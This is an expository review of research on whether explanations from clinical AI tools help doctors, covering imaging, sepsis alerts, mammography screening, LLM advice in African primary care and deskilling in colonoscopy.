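*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies, including one of brain scans that found hardly any benefit from explanations even with a helpful model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant, and it could have come from another look at the scans, since the heat maps always came last. The heat maps could also have helped with some predictions and hurt with others, which these overall percentages wouldn't show.

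Doctors may not look at explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin and a nurse played by one of the researchers, and tracked the physicians' eyes with glasses. For a patient with sepsis, they chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses next to four kinds of explanation, and could change their own. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some of them unsafe.

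Physicians looked at the AI screen far more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704 when it was safe). Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The physicians seem to have noticed something wrong with the dose, which they could compare with the one they had just chosen, but mostly not to have turned to the explanations to find out more. Afterwards they rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but the kinds they rated highest weren't the ones they had looked at most.

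Ud Din and colleagues found a similar mismatch between opinions and results. Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions:

- two found that explanations helped;
- two found that they did harm;
- one had mixed results;
- one found no effect.

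In one of the two harmful cases, clinicians went along with 86% of predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) also reports that the most detailed explanations in a breast cancer tool did worse than the least detailed on every measure.

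This is thin evidence. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The only study to test explanations live in a hospital followed 45 emergency physicians, who didn't change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions and heat maps.

Research beyond medical imaging hasn't found a clear average benefit either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when the AI's advice is good and do about as much harm when it is bad.

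### How an explanation persuades

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gains and losses from explanations separately, in an experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the best choice. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model that answered about 73% of the questions correctly, and divided the points again. The researchers paid students more for accurate answers. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw GPT-4o's reasons for it.

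| Average share of points on the correct drug, after the advice | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanations | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the two differences as 4.3 and 4.6 points, the same pattern. Explanations still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points because the AI was usually right. Even without explanations, students did very badly when the AI was wrong, so the advice itself caused most of the loss in accuracy.

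Explanations did the most harm when students had been right at first and the AI then recommended a wrong drug. These students left 35.7% of their points on the correct drug if they saw no explanation, but only 21.3% if they saw one. When the AI agreed with them, explanations made almost no difference. Students who had been wrong at first gained about 14 points from explanations of correct advice. So explanations helped students correct their own mistakes but made them less likely to reject the AI's.

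Khanna and colleagues explain this with a model of persuasion. A student who knows how accurate the AI is should move some points to the drug it recommends, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how many. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation multiplies the weight the student gives to the recommendation:

points on the recommended drug = (p × a × w) / (p × a × w + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / 4)

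Here p is the share of points the student first gave that drug, a is the AI's accuracy, and 4 is the number of other drugs. The persuasive weight w is 1 without an explanation and grows as the explanation becomes more convincing.

Suppose a student rightly gives a drug only 5% of their points, but an AI that is right 73% of the time wrongly recommends it. Without an explanation, the student should move to 36% and may well still prefer the correct drug. If an explanation doubles the weight the student gives the recommendation (w = 2), the student ends up at 53% and favours the wrong drug. The same doubling would help a student who started out wrong and received good advice.

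For an explanation to help people tell good advice from bad, it would have to make them rely on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations don't do this, because a language model writes its reasons to fit the answer it has given, whether or not that answer is correct. A human adviser who is unsure tends to hesitate and hedge, and listeners notice, but the model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

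The account's last step assumes that wrong answers come with reasons as convincing as those for right answers, which is a strong assumption. If the reasons were even slightly weaker, a careful reader could still learn something from them. But the students behaved much as the account predicts. Khanna and colleagues used how far each student moved their points to work out how accurate the student must have thought the AI was. Without explanations, this implied accuracy was 83.9% when the AI was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. With explanations, both figures rose by a similar amount, to 88.2% and 79.2%. The students had some ability to sense bad advice, since they trusted the AI less when it was wrong, but explanations didn't improve that ability. They also overrated the AI before reading any reasons, which accounts for most of the over-reliance.

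One remedy is to show how uncertain the AI is. Half of the students saw percentages for the AI's top two choices instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered their scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations make people overconfident when the AI is uncertain, because a story about why the 70% option is best makes the 30% option easy to forget. However, the difference between 6.6 and 3.1 could be due to chance. Students who saw both the percentages and an explanation still did better against wrong advice than those who saw a single drug and an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%). So the percentages seem to have helped, and the explanations seem to have undone part of the benefit.

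The participants were students answering exam questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer model would be wrong less often, so its explanations would be more useful on average. But it would probably also give more convincing reasons for its remaining mistakes. Xu made the same point about the skin experiment, telling Columbia University that people may find an answer more believable when it is fluently explained, even though it is no more likely to be right.

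In a smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students early in their training. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, and even correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

### When people can see the whole model

All of these explanations came from a separate method or a language model. People who can read the model itself, like the doctor with the kidney card, might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

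Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York using a simple formula. Some could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. For some it used two facts about each flat, such as its floor area, and for others it used eight. The researchers designed the formulas to give the same predictions for the same flats, so any difference in behaviour had to come from whether participants could see the formula or how many facts it used.

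The first ten flats were ordinary. The last two were odd (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model badly misjudged their prices. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions for the ordinary flats no more closely than other people did. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on the odd flats.

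The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In that experiment, participants who saw the formula corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the formula had distracted people from the strange combination of bathrooms and floor area. In a fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual flats. Without the message, participants who saw the formula did worse again, but the message removed the difference.

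So reading the model had distracted people from looking at the flat. A doctor could make the same mistake by checking that the kidney card's points add up and missing that this patient is a bodybuilder, whose creatinine is high because of muscle. At Tapestry, understanding the formula had led staff to overrule it too often, whereas here it led people to overrule it too little when it was badly wrong. In both cases, people understood the rule but misjudged when it would fail. A developer could also add a message about unusual cases to an opaque tool.

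The third experiment suggests that people should commit to an answer before they see the tool's. This advice is easy to follow, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. The students in Wuhan all wrote down their own answers first, and explanations still led many of them to abandon correct ones. In the skin experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's output ended up about as accurate as people who saw it first.

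### Where explanations have helped

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who had a much harder task than telling a melanoma from a mole. They had to name a skin disease in a photograph from memory, with up to three guesses. Their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and incorrect suggestions did little harm whatever explanation came with them.

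Written explanations didn't make the doctors more accurate than the AI's plain answer did, but they brought the doctors' confidence more into line with their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI. That correlation also held up when the AI was wrong, while other kinds of explanation weakened it. This could matter a lot for oversight, since a doctor who feels unsure about the cases they're likely to get wrong knows when to order a test or call a dermatologist. The experiment didn't give the doctors those options, so we don't know whether they would have used them.

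Xu and colleagues think that expertise protected the doctors from bad advice, because doctors used the explanation to test an opinion they already had, while members of the public used it to form one. Consistent with this, a comparison group of 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. But the doctors may also have been less affected because they were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, which left very few correct answers for bad advice to change. In the melanoma study, where clinicians were right about two-thirds of the time alone, wrong advice did a lot of damage.

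The melanoma study offers slight evidence that explanations help. In 359 cases, the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 170 of these cases with plain advice and in 160 with explanations, so explanations may have corrected ten diagnoses. But the clinicians judged the same lesions in several rounds, and a difference that small could also come from familiarity or chance. The original report, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that their confidence and their trust in the system rose significantly.

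The most favourable result comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others got a plain diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

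Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures don't support that very well. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step diagnoses 30.4% of the time. They followed wrong plain diagnoses between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the short accompanying text was also wrong. So the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. It did make them more willing to accept good advice in some cases. The advice was also better, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for a plain answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But with only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group, the study provides little evidence about catching errors.

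The list of five was clearly worse. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. The researchers think a list of named options can make people stop considering anything else. If so, the format can matter more than whether the tool explains itself.

### Persuading and checking

These results make more sense if we consider what a reader can do with an explanation. One case in Wuhan was a 68-year-old with a past heart attack, slightly high cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another fat in the blood. GPT-4o put 70% on atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% on fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. Its explanation covered the laboratory results and included the advice that statins such as atorvastatin should come first for patients at very high risk.

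A student can confirm that the explanation quotes the results correctly. But the choice of drug depends on which of the two fats to treat first at these levels, and the explanation states a conclusion about that without supporting it. Someone could use the same numbers to write an equally smooth paragraph for fenofibrate. To check the conclusion, a student would have to know the treatment guideline already, and then wouldn't need the explanation. Without that knowledge, the student can only judge how convincing the paragraph sounds.

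Software might read a patient's 400-page record and warn the doctor not to give penicillin. It says the patient had a severe reaction in 2019 and links to the hospital letter that describes it. If the letter is about a different drug, the doctor can read two lines and know within a minute that the warning has no basis, without having to trust the software or understand how it works.

The difference is mostly in how long checking takes. If the software is right 95% of the time, a doctor has to check 20 warnings on average to find one mistake. At a minute per warning, that takes 20 minutes. If the doctor had to search the whole record for an hour each time, it would take 20 hours, which is too long to be practical. An explanation helps people catch errors when it makes checking an answer much faster than working it out from scratch. That is much easier to achieve for a fact in a letter than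 for a judgement about a shadow on a scan.

A check like this also covers only what the software cites. Suppose a later letter showed that the patient isn't allergic, but the software missed it. The doctor would open the 2019 letter, find the reaction described there and wrongly accept the warning.

A tool's reasoning can contain errors even when its answer is right. In an example from Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a cancer that had started in the eye. Surgeons had removed the eye, partly to get tissue for a diagnosis, and GPT-4 headed one step "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no result from that tissue. A radiologist could check that in seconds. Yet radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained an error (94.0%) as when it didn't (90.8%). They may have missed the errors, or they may have looked at the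 scan and sensibly agreed with the diagnosis anyway.

Evidence that people can check can also be one-sided. In the skin experiment, people could compare the photograph with similar images, but the software only showed images with the same label as its own answer. When it wrongly answered melanoma, people saw melanomas and no moles, and they did worse than people who saw no images. A fairer test would show the closest examples of both melanomas and moles. The two imaging studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance were both designed to make clinicians think again, and one used contrasting explanations.

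Even a very easy check doesn't help if people skip it. Vicente and Matute asked participants to classify pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. People can do this well on their own, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see, but participants still followed some of them. They followed fewer when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. In another of their experiments, a general warning about AI errors also helped, but people with the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people without the AI.

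## What happens when hospitals adopt accurate tools that nobody can read?

Most experiments on explanations are short and put no patients at risk, but hospitals have used opaque models on real patients for years. One of the fullest records of their use is in detecting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs of sepsis can have many other causes, so many hospitals run software that scans every patient's record and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely.

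### A sepsis model that failed outside testing

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. It flagged 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

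Epic's calculations were correct, but one of the researchers explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the condition began. Timing matters because a warning is only useful if it comes before the doctor has identified the problem. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 63% of the time before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture.

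The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by reflecting the doctor's suspicion. The pneumonia models had learned the asthma pattern in a similar way.

Anyone reading a list of the model's inputs could have noticed the antibiotics and asked about them, which favours legibility. But the model was a logistic regression, the readable kind that the pneumonia researchers had chosen. In 2022 Epic released a replacement that combines many decision trees and is harder to follow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

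| Health system | AUC of new model | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's alert threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan has to set it at 14 to catch the same share. The last two columns also show how much a result depends on what researchers count. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so they can count either patients or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about one in 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12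 hours.

Testing a model that is already in use can also make it look more accurate than it is, because clinicians act on its alerts. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to order both. The team found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. A hospital can avoid the problem by first running a model without showing anyone the scores, but the four systems already depended on sepsis alerts and couldn't turn them off for a test.

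### Sepsis systems that clinicians took up

Johns Hopkins built its own system, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), and used it at five hospitals. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the system for two years. TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%), including 82% of the patients who had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. A doctor or other senior clinician recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts. Staff typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from earlier systems, and staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

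The 89% includes clinicians who disagreed with the alert. Overall, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they judged and dismissed the rest, which for drug alerts would be called a 62% override rate. That is lower than most override rates for drug alerts, and the clinicians who dismissed a TREWS alert had at least considered the patient.

It's harder to tell how good the clinicians' judgements were. When they judged alerts for patients who had sepsis, they confirmed 71% and dismissed the rest. Some of those dismissals may have been correct at the time, because an alert could arrive before the sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts in total, but only 5,388 of those patients met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The criteria rely on hospital records and will have missed some real cases, but many of the other 5,256 alerts were probably false alarms.

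Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or left it unanswered. A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) found that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. This work was observational, though some commentators call it a trial. Every hospital had the system, and the researchers compared patients by whether their clinicians responded quickly.

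A patient with obvious sepsis is likely to get a quick confirmation and quick antibiotics, whatever the software does. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed more alerts when key symptoms were absent. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only those that were in the records. The senior author works with Bayesian Health, a company that sells this kind of software.

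Other evidence on outcomes is limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts based on machine learning and found only three that measured what happened in care as well as accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. The trial is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, although the gain was modest.

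### What stood in for understanding

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals that used TREWS. Most couldn't explain how the model differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed it also checked measurements against fixed thresholds. The system could show which features had mattered for a patient, but clinicians had little time to look, and they didn't think knowing how the model had reached its result in a given case would change what they did.

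Clinicians had other reasons to trust the model. They had watched it work on their own patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had tested the model on and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Clinicians could also question the developers during training and ask for changes to the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts.

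One of those changes made the alerts easier to check. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. That gave up some of the early warning, the usual selling point of a sepsis model, but it let doctors check an alert against evidence at the bedside without understanding how the model reached its conclusion.

At Duke University Hospital, specially trained nurses from the rapid response team monitor the results of Sepsis Watch, a system that uses a deep learning model. In *The Human Body Is a Black Box*, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020) describe how a nurse reviews a high-risk patient's record and then phones the emergency doctor, who decides what to do. The nurse can answer the doctor's questions about the patient, but not about the inside of the model. Duke's team also wrote a one-page label with the model's purpose,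 its measured accuracy and warnings about when not to use it. This arrangement takes staff time, and a hospital would struggle to hire a team of nurses for every model it buys.

These substitutes aren't equally good. A colleague's recommendation is worth little if the colleague hasn't checked the results, and hundreds of hospitals had in effect recommended the first Epic model by installing it. Doctors soon learn from experience that a model produces false alarms, because each one wastes a few minutes, but they get no alert when it misses a patient with sepsis. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases only by going back through the records. Local validation is the substitute most likely to expose such misses, provided that the test counts only predictions made early enough to help.

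### Mammography

Breast screening suits this approach unusually well. Radiologists do the same task thousands of times, and within a few years a cancer registry shows most of the cancers they missed. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so a hospital has a clear standard to compare against.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual two readings or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas, but not how the network had arrived at them. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026, after the researchers had followed the women for two years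 to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial gives good evidence that this way of using AI isn't much worse than two radiologists, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

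AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can separate the two, and the trial wasn't large enough to measure deaths from breast cancer. These questions apply to screening in general, and a legible network wouldn't make them easier to answer.

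Measured results like these have encouraged screening programmes to use AI even though radiologists can't follow how it works. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. Radiologists using it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The study was observational, so radiologists' choices about when to use the AI may account for part of the difference.

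The German system also alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, prompting them to look again. Radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the 3,959 alerts, as clinicians do with many other alerts, but the 1,077 they accepted led them to diagnose 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

### Too much weight and too little

Laboratory experiments are less reassuring about how radiologists use AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists put 50 mammograms into standard risk categories with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong.

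| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The harm in a clinic should be smaller, because choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to call a woman back, and real screening software is presumably wrong less often. But the experiment shows that radiologists can't be counted on to catch the AI's errors.

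Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its estimates as independent evidence when they often weren't. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow, and the AI gives a high estimate because of the same shadow, their agreement adds little evidence but may make the radiologist much more confident.

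The two experiments are compatible, because a radiologist can rely on the AI for a hard category and ignore it on a familiar kind of X-ray. Telling radiologists to trust AI more would fix the second problem but make the first one worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or the radiologist than to have the radiologist use the AI's advice. MASAI partly followed this approach by having the AI decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. That part of its benefit didn't depend on anyone weighing the AI's opinion correctly.

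### AI Consult in Kenya

Sepsis and mammography models each cover one condition, whereas a language model can be used for almost any patient. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the record, the software sends it to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red brings up a pop-up with a reason and a suggested action, which the officer has to acknowledge. The officer can read the advice and compare it with the patient, but can't see how the model produced it.

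Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Family doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each case.

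Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI Consult and 401 saw officers without it.

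The researchers also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely in 49.4% and mostly in 42.4%) and unsafe or inappropriate to any degree in only 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, that last figure still includes 484 unjustified decisions in which the officer followed at least part of the advice. An officer might, for instance, add the test that the alert suggested but keep an antibiotic that it advised against. A hospital that logged only whether the officer had responded would count this as a success. The advice here was mostly good, unlike many of the drug alerts that clinicians override, but the officers still used it badly.

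AI Consult improved the written record. In 2,000 visits the doctors reviewed, officers using it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. It made no clear difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The researchers found no serious harm they could attribute to the software, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

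Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why better notes might not have led to fewer treatment failures. Outcomes in primary care depend on much that happens outside the clinic. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback, which left less room for improvement. The officers were also free to ignore the advice, and the researchers gave them no incentive to follow it. All of these reasons are plausible, but the trial can't show which mattered most.

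### Better notes or better care?

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at Penda, found a clearer benefit. Half of the clinicians at 15 clinics got an almost identical version of AI Consult. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in one group and 4.3% in the other reported not feeling better, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

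Coaching seems to have made a large difference. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The software was improving over the same period, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

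The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most patients in primary care evidently get better even when a reviewer disagrees with their treatment, so a tool could prevent many of the errors reviewers find and hardly change how many patients are unwell two weeks later.

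The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some officers in its control group had probably used AI Consult already. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

Reviewers who see only the notes may also be too generous to a language model, which is good at writing notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

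The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and they changed prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The difference was 0.9 percentage points and could be chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines and included slightly more useless tests.

Senior doctors who saw only the notes for a selected group of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The doctors who had met the same patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The senior doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to follow a more aggressive treatment.

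Health workers in the Nigerian study also followed good advice only slightly more often than bad. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and about a third would have taken it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. In one case, a suggestion was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient's test later came back positive.

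These workers knew that a doctor would treat the patient, so they may have taken less care than usual. The doctor's plan is also an imperfect standard, and the researchers used another language model to sort the suggestions. Even so, the study casts doubt on the idea that people who are free to reject advice will filter out the bad parts.

The reviewers in Kenya judged the red alerts from records, without seeing the patients, so an officer who ignored an alert may sometimes have known something that wasn't in the notes. This could make the advice look better, and the officers' decisions worse, than they were. This gap in the records probably doesn't explain all of the 71.6%, since red alerts were for serious problems and reviewers found few of them unsafe.

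### Do clinicians lose skill?

Several clinicians interviewed about TREWS worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one claimed to have seen it happen. If they're right, a hospital could validate a tool together with its staff and find a few years later that the staff could no longer catch the tool's mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres that had introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three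 months afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

This was an observational study, and other things had changed too. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, which is 74% more than before. Busier doctors may look less carefully. When doctors used the AI in that period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. AI usually increases detection, so this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or that the doctors were more rushed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they might drop more easily.

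The usual kind of legibility wouldn't obviously help here. A doctor can check a mark on the screen immediately by looking at the spot. The worry is the places the software doesn't mark, where the doctor has to keep searching without a prompt.

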